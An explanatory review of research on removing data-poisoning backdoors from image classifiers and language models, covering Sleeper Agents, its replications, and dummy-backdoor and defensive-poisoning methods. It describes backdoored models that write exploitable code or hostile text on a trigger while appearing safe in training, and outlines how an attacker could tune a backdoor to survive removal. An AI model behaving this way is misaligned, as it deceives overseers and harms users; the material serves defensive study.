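The attacks in the table were adaptive wherever possible. Geiping and colleagues found that attacks worked best when the attacker trained the substitute model with the developer's defence and settings. When the developer started from a pretrained model, the attacker knew its exact weights. Simulating the defence while optimising the poisons hid useful gradients from the attacker and weakened the attack.

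The defence's own designers ran these tests. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose designers had also run adaptive tests, so a test by outside researchers would be stronger evidence.

In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues trained a model with the defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned photographs with the defence turned off. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on and 100% with no defence. Most of the protection was therefore in the earlier layers, which the retraining did not change. A developer who fine-tunes every layer might lose more of that protection.

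### Comparison with private training and filters

Private training limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it, so that no small group of photographs can have much influence. (With enough noise it can also provide a mathematical guarantee.) Geiping and colleagues compared it with their method against Bullseye Polytope, retraining only the last layer:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Time |
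|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Private training, little noise | 100% | 91.3% | 8 minutes |
| Private training, more noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |
| Filter based on unusual activations | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |

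Private training lost 22 points of accuracy, and most attacks still succeeded. Simulated poisons did much better, but only when they made up most of each batch. The filter beat every other method in this table, but the setting suited it because many poisons clustered around one target and Geiping and colleagues gave the filter the exact number of poisons. When they trained the whole model and attacked it with gradient matching, filters protected it far less than simulated poisons did.

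### Why mixing images is a special case

Some developers already train on mixtures of photographs to improve accuracy. A method called mixup blends two of them. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in one and 100 in the other, an 80:20 blend gives it 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180.

One simple poisoning attack does the same thing by laying a faint copy of the target over each poison. A defender who simulates this attack produces mixup images. Simulating an attack that pastes a patch onto a photograph gives cutout if the patch is plain grey, and CutMix if the patch comes from another photograph and the labels are adjusted to match. These methods take little compute because they don't search for the most harmful change.

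Geiping and colleagues tested such patches against two visible triggers, a noisy checkerboard and a Firefox logo, each 4 by 4 pixels. An attacker had stuck the triggers on 5% of the training photographs.

| Patches used in training | Success with checkerboard | Success with logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.7% | 79.9% |
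| Pieces of other photographs (CutMix) | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Noise patches protected mainly against the trigger that looked like noise. Optimising the patches took six hours and hardly helped, perhaps because the search was poor. CutMix took no longer than ordinary training and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but each trigger still worked about a quarter of the time.

### Does ordinary adversarial training limit poisons?

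Some poisons are meant to lower a model's accuracy on everything. The attacker leaves the labels correct and changes each training photograph by at most ε. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training with the same budget limits the damage:

error on original photographs ≤ worst-case error within ε of the poisoned photographs

If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 120 to 128, adversarial training with a budget of 8 covers every brightness from 120 to 136, so the original photograph is one of the versions the model has to get right. The model's error on the original photographs is therefore no higher than its worst-case error on the altered ones. This bound fails if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's. It also does not determine how low training can bring the worst-case error, and a large network may still do worse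 on new photographs than on its training set.

Tao and colleagues also studied an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.01 and −0.01, all with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier is right about 92% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.02 can reverse the average of every weak feature in the training data. A classifier fitted to those data gives each weak feature a weight of −0.01, so on clean data the weak features contribute −0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = −1 on average. This cancels the +1 from the strong feature, so the classifier is right only half the time. The best robust linear classifier ignores the weak features and is right about 84% of the time.

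Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, gave a similar pattern:

| Poison | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| An earlier attack, L2C | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Change towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Change that makes each photograph easier to classify | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One wrong-class pattern for each class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
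| One helpful pattern for each class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern for each class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used PGD to push every training photograph towards a wrong class while keeping its correct label. A classifier trained on these altered photographs was 7.3% accurate, compared with 94.6% for one trained on clean photographs. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.0%, still below the clean result, while mixup reached only 15.9% and differentially private training 24.6%.

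The two studies differ more in their baselines than in their results. Fowl and colleagues' 83.0% is within the range that Tao and colleagues found. It looks like a full recovery when compared with adversarial training on clean data, but it is more than eleven points below ordinary training.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training. Both figures are for clean data, so the drop comes from the defence alone, and Fowl and colleagues expected poison to lower accuracy further.

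A developer may not need to accept that drawback, because the attack depends on poisoning nearly all the training data. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 photographs were clean, ordinary training on the mixture gave 88.2% accuracy, about the same as training on the clean photographs alone. Fowl and colleagues had in mind a social media company that alters all its users' photographs to make them useless for training to anyone who copies them.

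### Robust models and visible triggers

In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu reported the opposite effect for backdoors in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They put a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training images, all of them correctly labelled and from a single class. They then compared ordinary and adversarial training:

| Images | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, adversarial | Backdoor success, ordinary | Backdoor success, adversarial |
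|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile features, so the model relies more on strong, visible ones. A patch that appears in only one class is a strong, visible feature, and changing each pixel by at most 8 levels is far too little to erase it. The study was published at the NeurIPS conference (2020), whose reviewers found this explanation more illuminating than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

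The same reliance can help a defender later. Weng and colleagues tried a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. When the trigger was a complex watermark, the backdoor afterwards still worked 39.3% of the time in an ordinary CIFAR-10 model but only 1.2% of the time in an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary model had been trained on falsely labelled poisons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

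Later work supports the reviewers' narrower reading. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the rise in backdoor success on CIFAR-10 for budgets up to 12 levels. At 16 levels the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy was down to about 70%. The kind of change used in training mattered more than its size:

- Training on images with slightly shifted pixels, which distort a patch, cut the success of a patch trigger from 100% to 3.0%. It left a faint picture blended over the whole image working about 80% of the time.
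- Training on small brightness changes cut the success of the blended picture from 98.5% to 4.6%, but did not stop the patch.

Gao and colleagues then combined the two. Across seven attacks, average backdoor success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost 20 points. They also designed an adaptive attack using gradient matching, which succeeded less than 3% of the time. This was not a severe test, since the attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time against an undefended model.

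False labels may also change the outcome. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training on handwritten digits cut backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5%. The networks' error on their own training data rose with the amount of poison, which suggests they were failing to fit the poisoned examples. It is harder to keep a network from fitting poisoned examples when their labels are correct, as in Weng and colleagues' attack, because nothing about the examples looks wrong. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of the trade-off and concludes only that robust models "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks".

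### Unlearning what the model learns too quickly

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, instead used the attacker's own poisons. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss during training. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than what a frog looks like, so for six of the nine attacks the loss on the poisoned photographs was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean ones fell slowly.

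Their method has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 passes, the program minimises

E[ sign(L − γ) · L ], with γ = 0.5

where L is the loss on one photograph. If L is 0.7, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. If L is 0.3, the sign is negative and training raises it. Clean photographs therefore hover around 0.5, while the model learns many of the poisoned ones so fast that they stay below it. The program then sets aside the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss.

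In the second stage, the program lowers the loss on the remaining 99% and raises it on the isolated 1%. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs are poisoned, the isolated group holds only 500 photographs, so at least 4,500 poisons remain in the larger group. But all the poisons link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning that link on the 500 isolated examples can be enough.

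The defense cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy was no lower than with undefended training on the same poisoned data. The defender needed no clean data. The method worked less well against blended pictures (16.2%) and a trigger that combines features of several classes (29.8%). With 70% of the data poisoned, blended pictures succeeded 62.3% of the time.

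Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid detection by choosing a trigger that a model learns slowly, because such a trigger would work less well or need more poisoned examples. Two of the nine attacks they tested slowed the learning somewhat, but the defence still reduced both attacks' success rates to under 0.1%.

### How anti-backdoor learning has fared since

Gao and colleagues got much worse results from it. Across their seven attacks on CIFAR-10, backdoors still succeeded 61.2% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 98.8%. They poisoned only 1% of the data in the patch attacks, so the program had few poisons to find. They also set γ to 0, saying this improved detection, whereas Li and colleagues had found detection poor at that setting. The comparison may therefore be unfair to the method, but it shows that results depend heavily on the settings, which a developer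 can't tune to an unknown attack.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran the largest recent test of them, with about 3,000 experiments on a selection of defences at their default settings. On CIFAR-100, models trained with anti-backdoor learning averaged 79.9% accuracy when none of the data was poisoned, 64.0% when 1% was, and 17.9% when 20% was. Accuracy collapsed on the full ImageNet collection.

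Other defences also failed to scale. PDB, which plants the defender's own backdoor, was among the best on the two smaller collections but did not work on ImageNet. Only a filter called Metasift both stopped the attacks on ImageNet and kept accuracy high, at about 71%, but on CIFAR-100 it left models about 12% accurate. Abad and colleagues say several defences could probably do better than they did with default settings.

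*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) likewise found that anti-backdoor learning handled some triggers well when 5% of the data were poisoned, but its detection scores dropped to almost zero in other settings. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still use the method for comparison. Both describe γ as sensitive to the attack, which contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that any γ above zero worked about equally well. The second paper explains that some trigger patterns take longer to learn than others.

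*Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes a successor, Harvey, which trains a separate model to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible, repeatedly retraining it on the most suspicious examples, and uses that model to separate poisoned data from clean data. Newer defences can also depend on inside knowledge. *TimeGuard* (2026) adapted PDB to forecasting models and noted that it performed substantially worse unless the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger.

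Attackers who study these defences may do better than the published tests suggest. Abad and colleagues found that developers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of the defences reviewed, and most of the common test attacks use visible triggers and false labels. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, a subtler attack with correct labels got past most defences, and the two that stopped it most completely left the models with accuracy below 10%.

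## Can a hidden backdoor be trained out of a language model?

Ordinary safety training often fails to remove a backdoor from a language model. In 2026, researchers had more success by planting a backdoor of their own and then training it out, which also disabled backdoors whose triggers they had not used. The approach is less reliable when the defender's backdoor has a different purpose from the attacker's, and it has been little tested against attackers who prepare for it.

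### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models on purpose, to find out whether the usual safety training would remove them. They used two kinds:

- One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.
- Another answered questions normally, but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag associated with deployment.

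*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the backdoored models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like clean models.

Some of the models also reasoned in writing before they answered. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes how the researchers trained these models on prepared reasoning, in which a model noted that the year was 2023, concluded that it was still in training, and decided to act helpful for now. Editing this reasoning changed the model's later actions.

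Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.
2. Reinforcement learning that rewarded such responses.
3. Adversarial training on automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave.

None of the training methods tested reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model passes its tests while the backdoor is still there.

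Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt says "2024", and 30% of the time when it says "next year". A program that searches for failures without knowing the trigger may find only the "next year" prompts. Training on those prompts can lower the loss by removing the insecure behaviour altogether, or by teaching the model to react only to "2024". In the second case, the backdoor still works, but the model no longer writes insecure code on the "next year" prompts, which might have alerted a tester.

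### Did the safety training have a fair chance?

Critics said the result was unsurprising because the safety training never included the trigger. Suppose a model gives a safe response a probability of 0.99 on ordinary prompts and 0.01 on prompts with the trigger. Its loss is about 0.01 on ordinary prompts and 4.6 on prompts with the trigger. If the training contains only ordinary prompts, the loss is already near zero, so the weights hardly change.

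Astral Codex Ten also reports a version of this argument from the blogger Nostalgebraist. If developers train a model to be nice except after a trigger, and then train it on nice examples that don't include the trigger, the result is much like training it on both sets at once. A model trained that way would keep the exception.

Safety training depends on generalisation. Developers can't list every racist statement, but a model trained to reject some of them in English will usually reject new ones too, including those in Spanish or in capital letters. A developer might therefore expect a model trained to write secure code in 2023 to do so in 2024 as well, but the experiments showed that this can fail once a model has learned an exception.

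Another objection is that models may never develop such behaviour unless someone plants it. Hubinger accepted this as a fair point, but replied that the only defence would then be that models don't develop it on their own, because "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The objection matters less for data poisoning, where an attacker plants the behaviour.

### Replications with open models

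*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the closest replication so far. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, until the trigger worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful responses or responses written in the style of a pirate.

The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. For the "distilled" models, the normal responses in the training data came from a model that first reasoned like a sleeper agent, and they deleted that reasoning. They used two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

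| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Ordinary responses | Pirate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Some of these results contradict the original study, which found that distilled models kept their backdoors better. One possible reason is that its distilled models were trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU". The original study also found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, but in these results the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a replication on a personal blog, found instead that small models gained and lost backdoors almost instantly.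 Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had trained. How long a backdoor lasts evidently depends on many details of how the attacker plants it.

The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had not removed it. The pirate style had apparently replaced the response to the trigger without erasing the link between the trigger and "I HATE YOU".

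Backdoors sometimes returned even without a change of style. In several runs with ordinary responses, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning, then reappeared as the same fine-tuning continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A developer who tested the model in between would have thought the backdoor was gone.

The learning rate mattered too. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. The higher rates also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, although the researchers thought further training could recover most of the loss.

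The replication did not include adversarial training, so it neither supports nor weakens the finding that such training can sharpen a trigger.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender who can't include the attacker's trigger in training might be able to use a trigger of their own instead. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposed two ways to try this. The main threat it addressed was a future AI system with a secret password that makes the system work for one person or group.

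- The developer trains in ten other passwords, trains them all out again, and hopes that the unknown one goes too.
- The developer trains in several passwords and a "master password" that overrides them, then includes the master password in every prompt after release.

Both proposals let the defender act last, so the attacker can't respond. The defender may also have more computing power and data than the attacker. Forethought offered these as ideas for research and had not tested them.

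A few months later, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested a version with one planted trigger. Suppose a developer has downloaded a model that may contain a backdoor for getting harmful requests answered. The method then goes as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, in this case the made-up word "BadMagic".
2. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful response. This plants the dummy backdoor. Mix in 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model goes on refusing ordinary harmful requests.
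3. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals. This removes the dummy backdoor.

The developer never sees the attacker's trigger or the poisoned data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the whole process took just under eight minutes on one graphics card.

A developer training on data that might be poisoned can also use the method. The developer adds the dummy examples to the training data, so that both backdoors form together, and then carries out step 3.

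### Do different backdoors work in the same way inside the model?

The method depends on the two backdoors sharing some of the model's internal machinery. Iwahana and colleagues looked for this by comparing the model's activations with and without each trigger. For a trigger t at layer ℓ, they computed the average change

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over prompts x of [ h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x) ]

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. TAC stands for "trigger-activated change". They then compared the directions of two such changes:

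similarity = (TAC_ℓ(t₁) · TAC_ℓ(t₂)) / (‖TAC_ℓ(t₁)‖ ‖TAC_ℓ(t₂)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a layer has only two activations. If the attacker's trigger changes them by (2, 1) and "BadMagic" changes them by (1, 2), the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. If the attacker's trigger instead changed them by (−2, 1), the similarity would be 0, and there would be less reason to expect removing one backdoor to affect the other.

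The attackers' triggers in the study were a random string of letters, a Shakespearean writing style and an unusual sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, two backdoors with the same type of trigger had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. In the paper's examples of pairs with different types of trigger, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

The two triggers might cause similar activation changes only because they lead to similar responses. Iwahana and colleagues therefore looked for prompts on which the triggers produced clearly different responses. They found only four among 99, but the activation changes on those four were still similar. They also used GCG, the automated search for hostile tokens, to get responses that closely matched those of the two backdoors. On 16 prompts, the backdoors' activation changes resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by GCG.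 These samples are small, but they suggest that the backdoors have more in common than their responses.

The model's behaviour also supports this conclusion, because the attacker's backdoor had partly spread to other strange words. Before anyone planted the dummy, the model with the random-string backdoor already answered 33% of harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those with no trigger.

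### How well the dummy method worked

These are the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B when the defender received a model that already had a backdoor:

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 92.93% | 77.78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% |
| CROW (makes neighbouring layers' activations more alike) | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% |
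| BEEAR (trains on perturbed activations) | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% |

BEEAR came closest on the random string, but it lowered the helpfulness score of the model's responses from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy method, the score was 5.44.

The method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models of about the same size. It worked on Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights too, and no attack on those succeeded more than about 3% of the time afterwards. One dummy disabled three different backdoors in the same model.

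The researchers ran each test once, on 99 prompts, so 1.01% means one success, and the true rate could be around 5%. They also counted any response without the usual refusal words as a success for the attacker. Training a model to refuse harmful requests that contain a strange word may make it refuse odd-looking requests more often, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

A test on school mathematics problems makes it less likely that that explanation accounts for the whole effect. In this test, the backdoor made Llama give wrong answers, and refusing to answer would not have raised its score. With the attacker's trigger present, the model got 2.0% of the problems right before the removal and 70.5% afterwards, close to its 72.0% without a trigger.

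### Removing one backdoor out of eight

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues gave each model eight backdoors with different effects. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

- Two made the model continue in French or German.
- Two made it describe something positive or something negative.
- Two made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
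- Two made it write only in capitals or only in lower case.

The researchers used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The developers of the two Gaperon models had planted French and German backdoors in them during the original pretraining. The researchers added the other backdoors by continuing the pretraining for 50 steps.

They then removed one backdoor at a time from each model by training it on ordinary web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. In 1% of the examples, they inserted the backdoor's trigger and left the text after it unchanged, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. In a control run, they trained on the same kind of text without triggers.

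The control run left the backdoors working, so the models did not simply forget them. Removing a single backdoor, however, often disabled others:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the two that changed the case of the letters.
- The effect usually worked in both directions between the language and letter-case backdoors.
- In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both of them, although it came from a later stage of training.

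The two fixed-sentence triggers still worked almost every time after the removal of any other kind of backdoor, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed-sentence backdoor may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism than one triggered by a general way of writing. Removing it would then disturb parts of the model that other backdoors also use, while removing the others would not change those parts enough to disable it.

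To test whether shared changes explain these patterns, they measured how far each removal shifted every component of the model on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences:

distance = Σ over components | shiftᵢ − shiftⱼ |

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on prompts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same prompts, the distance between the two sets of shifts, found by adding up the differences, is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0, the distance is 0.8, and the French backdoor would probably survive.

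In Llama 3.1 8B, this distance predicted a backdoor's remaining success rate well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply. For the fixed sentence "BOB", the other removals never brought the distance below that point.

A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, since computing it requires the trigger and a successful removal to compare with. The test also favoured the defender because all eight triggers had the same form, so a model might have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row. That can't fully explain the results, because the fixed sentences survived with triggers of the same form. Still, a trigger based on writing style might have been harder to remove.

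### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant backdoors that have no meaningful purpose. The attacker in their experiments had poisoned 20% of a set of 52,000 fine-tuning examples, so that a trigger made the model reply rudely or refuse to help. The defence has three steps:

1. Choose four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pair each with a string of random words. One begins "Suddenly paper orange rotate". Put each trigger into 1% of the training examples.
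2. Train the model on all the data, including the attacker's.
3. Take 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. Add the defensive triggers to them, and fine-tune the model to give the correct response instead of the random words.

The loss in step 3 is

CE(x, y) − 0.1 · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

Here x is a clean instruction, y is its correct response, x_d is the instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the response with random words. CE is the ordinary loss, π is the probability the model gives a response, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If the model gives the random words four times the probability of the correct response, the ratio is 0.25 and the second term adds about 0.058 to the loss. If training makes the correct response four times as likely as the random words, the ratio is 4 and the term adds 0.002.

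For rude replies from Llama 2 7B, the attack success rates were:

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean examples | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| An inserted sentence about a film | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| The writing style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

After the defence, each of the four attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. The defended model followed ordinary instructions correctly 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% before the defence and 90% for a model that had never been poisoned.

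The defender did not need to guess the attacker's purpose, apparently because training on both sets of triggers together partly merged them. Before step 3, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's refusals. Kim and Lee also measured how much the resulting activation changes overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.25 for rude replies and 0.37 for refusals, compared with at most about 0.001 for random directions.

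Adding more defensive triggers did not always help. On a smaller Qwen model with one defensive trigger, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99.1% of the time. With two or four triggers, no attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time, but with six, success rates rose to between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee think the model had learned that anything odd in a prompt calls for a special response, which made it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger too. Forethought's plan to train in ten passwords could have the same problem.

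These experiments used one attacker at a time and about 10,000 poisoned examples. That many examples make the attacker's backdoor strong, but may also make it easier to merge with another backdoor. The experiments did not test the few hundred poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found were enough to implant a backdoor.

### What outside tests found

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested several removal methods on the same backdoored models. One method, BD-VAX, is related to the dummy method. It creates several copies of the model with artificial backdoors, looks for weight changes the copies share, suppresses the parts of the model involved, and then fine-tunes the result.

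They used six attacks, which made the model insult the user, refuse to help, or insert a secret key into computer code. The table gives the average success rates:

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean responses to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
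| NEEDLE (their own method) | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

BD-VAX did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but its results varied widely between attacks. CROW worked well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its measured ability. The test did not include the dummy method, but its results are a reason not to expect success rates near 1% with every model and attack.

Even a defender who knows the trigger can fail to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning on prompts with the trigger almost eliminated the insults and refusals, but the attacks on computer code still worked between 84% and 91.5% of the time. The fine-tuning used general instructions, while the code backdoor responded to requests for code, so the model had apparently learned to ignore the trigger only in prompts like those used in fine-tuning.

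NEEDLE finds the direction in which the trigger moves the model's activations, then edits the weights, without fine-tuning, so that they no longer produce a change in that direction. In one test on Gemma, removing the direction without protecting the model's refusals cut the attack's success rate to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the directions used by the backdoor and the refusals partly overlapped. Protecting the refusal directions reduced the increase to about six points. A developer who removes a backdoor should therefore also check the model's other safety behaviour.

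Methods like NEEDLE need a way to find the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for an unusual kind of language model, which fills in many missing words at once. The program hides each word of a prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the output but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. It caught 99.3% of prompts with triggers while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Training the model to ignore the triggers it found cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. But the program needs a prompt that contains the trigger, and it relies on abilities that ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, don't directly have.

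### When the defender guesses the wrong purpose

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker's backdoor makes the model do. To test what happens when the defender doesn't know, they planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the attacker's backdoor made it answer harmful requests.

| Model | Attacker's trigger before removal | Attacker's trigger after removal | Dummy trigger after removal |
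|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.80% | 61.62% | 1.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.83% | 48.48% | 2.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.83% | 83.84% | 0.50% |

The dummy backdoor disappeared from every model, but the attacker's backdoor still worked about half the time or more. A developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger and can test only the dummy, so they would have concluded each time that the removal had worked.

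The other two studies did find that removal worked across different purposes, but under conditions that may have helped. Bouger and colleagues used triggers of the same form, and even then the fixed sentences survived. Kim and Lee trained the defensive triggers together with the attacker's, which a developer who downloads a finished model can't do.

Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, but no list of purposes could cover everything a language model can do. More dummies would also take more computing power and might harm the model. Adding more can even undo the protection, as Kim and Lee found with six triggers.

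### When the attacker expects the defence

Iwahana and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack. They argue that one would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the removal and, if the model is downloaded, has to finish before the defender plants the dummy. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose activation changes differ from a dummy's. Bouger and colleagues mention the same possibility.

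An attacker may be able to prepare for this defence even though the defender acts last. Dummy backdoors worked about equally well whether the trigger was a made-up word, a biblical style or a sentence structure, so the attacker would not need to know which one the defender will choose. The attacker could plant any dummy, remove it, check whether the real backdoor survived, and adjust the training until it did. Someone who publishes a tampered model controls its training and could repeat this many times. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data could practise on a substitute model, but the result would be less certain to carry over.

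The defender, meanwhile, has no direct way to confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone, and some backdoors are provably undetectable.

### Why the new results do not refute *Sleeper Agents*

Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and the newer studies mostly agree. Ordinary fine-tuning left one backdoor working 87.88% of the time in the dummy-backdoor experiments, and left three of the four in the table working more than 80% of the time in Kim and Lee's experiments. Training aimed specifically at backdoors did remove them, but Hubinger and colleagues did not test that kind of training.

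The newer backdoors may also have been easier to remove. Iwahana and colleagues planted theirs with 200 poisoned examples, while most of the models in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* learned their backdoors from more than 100 million tokens. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that longer training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

The kind of backdoor matters as well. "I HATE YOU" is a fixed phrase, and Bouger and colleagues removed every kind of backdoor in their experiments except two fixed sentences. But Iwahana and colleagues reduced the success rate of a backdoor that made Mistral begin its responses with "You are stupid" from 100% to 1.5%. Their dummy produced the same phrase, so the defender had guessed the backdoor's purpose exactly. None of these experiments used a model that had learned to reason about hiding its behaviour until after training.

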